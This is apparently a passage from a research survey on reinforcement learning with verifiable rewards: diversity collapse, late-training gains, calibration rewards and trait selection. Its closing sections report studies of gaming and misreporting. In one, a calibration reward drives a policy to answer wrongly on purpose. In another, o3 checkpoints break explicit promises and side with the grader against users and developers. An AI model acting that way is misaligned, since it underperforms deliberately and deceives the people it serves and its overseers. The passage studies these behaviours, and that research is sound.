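Without an entropy bonus, any mixture of correct responses earns the maximum reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response, but that policy is only one of those that earn the maximum. The objective allows the policy to collapse onto one response but doesn't require it, so the explanation for the collapse has to come from the path that training takes.

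Chance can keep narrowing the policy's range of answers after the wrong ones are gone. If a method rewards every correct answer without subtracting the group's average, each sample of A makes A more likely and B less likely, and each sample of B does the reverse. These changes cancel on average, but not in any particular run. Once B becomes rare, the policy seldom samples it, so B has few chances to recover. GRPO avoids this drift when every answer in a group is correct, because the advantages are then all zero.

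### Diversity collapse

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that any one sample is correct. If p falls from 2% to 0.2% on a hard problem, Pass@1 falls by only 1.8 points, but Pass@256 falls from 99% to 40%. Researchers call it diversity collapse when Pass@1 rises while Pass@k for large k falls.

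In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. They sampled eight answers per problem and gave each a reward of 1 or −1. After epoch 5, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on a validation set stayed at about 72%. The table gives averages over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, two harder tests.

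| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the first five epochs, Pass@1 rose by almost 11 points and Pass@256 fell by 4.5. Over the next fifteen, Pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points and Pass@256 fell by about another 4.5. This is strong evidence against the long schedule in this setup. The policy still failed on almost a quarter of its training attempts at the end, so this isn't quite late training, but the share of problems with at least seven of eight answers correct had risen from 16% to 64%.

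All the models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors the most likely tokens. A higher temperature might have recovered some of the lost solutions, so the results don't distinguish a permanent loss from a general sharpening of the probabilities.

Chen and colleagues argue that most updates can't improve Pass@256. One correct answer in eight attempts gives an estimate of about 1/8 for p, which puts Pass@256 within 2 × 10^−15 of 1. Eight attempts are too few to estimate p precisely, so they also calculated the expected benefit of raising p under a uniform prior. About 97% of that benefit came from problems with no correct answer in eight attempts.

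To test this, they trained only on problems whose eight answers were all wrong at the time of the update. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on the difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with one, four or eight correct answers tended to produce progressively larger declines.

However, the test changes the direction of the updates as well as the choice of problems. All the updates lower the probability of the sampled answers when every answer is wrong, because every reward is −1, and raise it when every answer is correct. The difference in Pass@256 could therefore come partly from that change in direction. The result also depends on not normalizing rewards within the group, since GRPO would give every answer in an all-wrong group zero advantage.

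Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems went unsolved as training continued. Some of these changes will be luck, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Still, the policy may have learned something new even if its average Pass@256 fell.

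Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by the expected benefit and skips those with almost none. They combined it with an existing method that gives less weight to rewards for correct answers. The table compares BBG with different lengths of training with the existing method alone.

| Training | OlympiadBench, Pass@1 | OlympiadBench, Pass@256 | MinervaMath, Pass@1 | MinervaMath, Pass@256 |
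|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| BBG, about 20 epochs | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Here the last fifteen epochs did improve Pass@1, by 2.2 and 2.9 points, so a user who samples only one answer is worse off if training stops early. BBG kept Pass@256 at its original level but also lost some Pass@1.

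Another remedy is to reward a set of answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for each patient and rewarded it for every correct one. Its answers were 100% distinct, compared with 62% for three samples from a model trained to give one diagnosis. Its lists also covered more of the correct diagnoses (0.79 against 0.62), but its top diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-diagnosis model.

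### Gains after training accuracy saturates

The best evidence for continuing comes from runs with a single training problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with GRPO. One of their problems asked for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, the model could already do most of the steps, and it usually failed only to give the final cube root in the form the checker required, which was 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate.

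Training accuracy leveled off before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a run on a different problem, the average score rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, long after training accuracy had leveled off. The better run ended with an average of 35.7%, up from 17.6% before training and close to the 35.9% reached by training on 1,209 problems.

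Part of the explanation is that a model with close to 100% accuracy still makes some mistakes it can learn from. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, 1,024 in all. Even with a success rate of 99.9%, about 64% of steps would contain at least one wrong answer. When only one of the eight answers is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, so the reward still provides a training signal, though rarely.

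Wang and colleagues found that this reward-driven part of the loss produced most of the improvement, so the effect differs from grokking, which usually depends on weight decay. A suitable entropy bonus helped further. It discourages the policy from concentrating on a few answers, so the policy keeps sampling different lines of reasoning and occasionally makes new mistakes.

However, the entropy bonus raised the model's score on the MATH500 test by 27.4 points even without any reward for correct answers. Some of the gain from one-example training must therefore come from changes that have little to do with the training problem. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better answer formatting, and they found that formatting also explains much of the gain from the full dataset. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a more lenient rule for locating the final answer raised the untrained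 model's scores.

Overfitting eventually appeared after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or more than a million sampled answers. The model's reasoning on the training problem turned into unreadable text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate, so stopping based on the training outputs alone would have been too early.

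The late gains did not appear with 1,209 training problems. Training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy did not improve significantly after step 1,000 and had started to fall. The one-example results measure the accuracy of single answers (Pass@1), which can rise while the policy loses rare solutions to hard problems, so they are compatible with diversity collapse.

### Reusing problems that the policy always solves

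As a policy improves, it answers more of its training problems correctly in all eight attempts, and those problems stop contributing to GRPO. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, collected about 4,300 such problems and tried to restore a useful signal. The most effective method was to prompt the policy itself for wrong solutions and put two in each group of eight. The six correct answers then get an advantage of 0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73.

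The table shows average scores over eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Correct solutions with the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Two imaginary failures added to each group | 29.2 | 32.9 |
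| Wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Ordinary GRPO still improved the models a little, partly because eight correct answers don't prove that a problem is fully solved. A policy with a 95% success rate gets all eight right about two thirds of the time, so later samples would include some failures.

The imaginary failures serve as a control because they enter the calculation of the mean and standard deviation but contain no text. Their only effect is to give every correct answer the same positive advantage. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this pushed the average score below its level before training. With eight imaginary failures instead of two, the model scored 3.7% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics test, compared with 27.4% under ordinary GRPO. Training harder on solved problems can therefore be harmful when it doesn't distinguish good reasoning from bad.

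Using self-written mistakes improved on ordinary GRPO by 9.0% and 6.4% in relative terms. It also helped when only 40% of the training problems were already solved. The gain was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 25.0 to 25.6, with scores rising on some tests and falling on others. Yang and colleagues measured only the accuracy of single answers, so it isn't clear whether the method preserves diversity.

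### Confidence under RLVR

A correctness reward gives no credit for expressing doubt. Ma and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO and measured confidence from its token probabilities. On the 2024 AIME problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although the final accuracy was only 42.5%.

The ECE can hide this change. Over five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose by more than confidence. A measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy went up, from 0.312 to 0.362. (Those values are too high for the formula in the paper, under which this measure could never exceed the ECE, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.)

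The policy's confidence also became slightly less reliable for separating its correct answers from its mistakes, with the AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749. Temperature scaling isn't designed to fix that. Ma and colleagues tried a separate classifier that predicts correctness from the token probabilities, but it ranked answers even less reliably. They didn't report results for temperature scaling, so a single temperature might have removed much of the calibration error.

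In calibration-aware methods, the policy states its confidence, and the reward depends on that number as well as on the answer. One such method, RLCR, subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, from the correctness reward. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, trains correctness and calibration separately. It updates the reasoning tokens based on correctness, and it trains the tokens that state the confidence toward a target that combines whether this answer was correct with how many answers in the group were correct.

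The group's success rate matters because DCPO uses the absolute difference between confidence and target. Suppose the policy solves a problem 70% of the time and states a confidence of c. If the target were only 1 or 0, the average difference would be 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, which is smallest at c = 1, so the policy would learn to claim certainty. With a target near 0.7, the best confidence to state is close to 0.7.

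| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated in words | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated in words | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The GRPO model lost 3 points of accuracy when it had to state its confidence, and RLCR, which combines the two rewards, was only 0.9 points below it under that condition. Most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from having to state its confidence, although Ma and colleagues attribute it to combining the rewards.

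Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when such a reward gives the policy an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and reports p as its confidence, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). If it deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence, it gets a perfect Brier score of zero. The correctness reward has to outweigh this advantage. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions with some of the source documents removed.

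| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | p | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | p² | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 2p² − p | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score alone | −p(1 − p) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, an honest attempt scores below zero on average whenever p is below one half, so giving up scores higher on the hard questions where accuracy fell most. With a single Brier score, an honest attempt scores at least zero on average. Training with the single Brier score produced a well-calibrated model and lowered accuracy only slightly (by up to about 2 points on a harder mathematics dataset), while training with the correctness reward alone produced the most overconfident model.

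So the right reward can correct most of the overconfidence, at least in runs like these. The mathematics runs by Ma and colleagues lasted three epochs, well short of late training. If the policy always solves a problem, it gets the best Brier score by stating 100% confidence. Very long training on a fixed set of problems could therefore make the policy overconfident on new ones again, as happens with image classifiers that fit all their training labels.

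### What longer training selects for

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody chose to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small simulated policy with GRPO and gave some of its actions a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when it happened to accompany better actions and less common when it accompanied worse ones. The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection on a trait depends on the trait's covariance with success. If every answer earns the same reward, that covariance is zero and selection through the reward stops.

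Reward-seeking is a concerning trait in which a model does what it believes the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, which taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task and others that it rewards honesty. They then counted how often each copy broke an explicit promise in order to finish a coding task.

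| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided more often with the grader against users or developers, while choices between parties other than the grader changed little. This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the run, but not that it grew after the reward had leveled off, because Højmark and colleagues compare early and late checkpoints rather than checkpoints before and after that point. The result also may not hold for other models, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication on the open model Olmo 3, did not find the effect.

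Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It covers reinforcement learning in general, so it too isn't specific evidence about training on a saturated reward. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that the variety of training tasks matters as well as the length of training. In that model, more varied tasks allow reward-seeking to dominate even when it starts out very rare, because the same strategy works in all of them.
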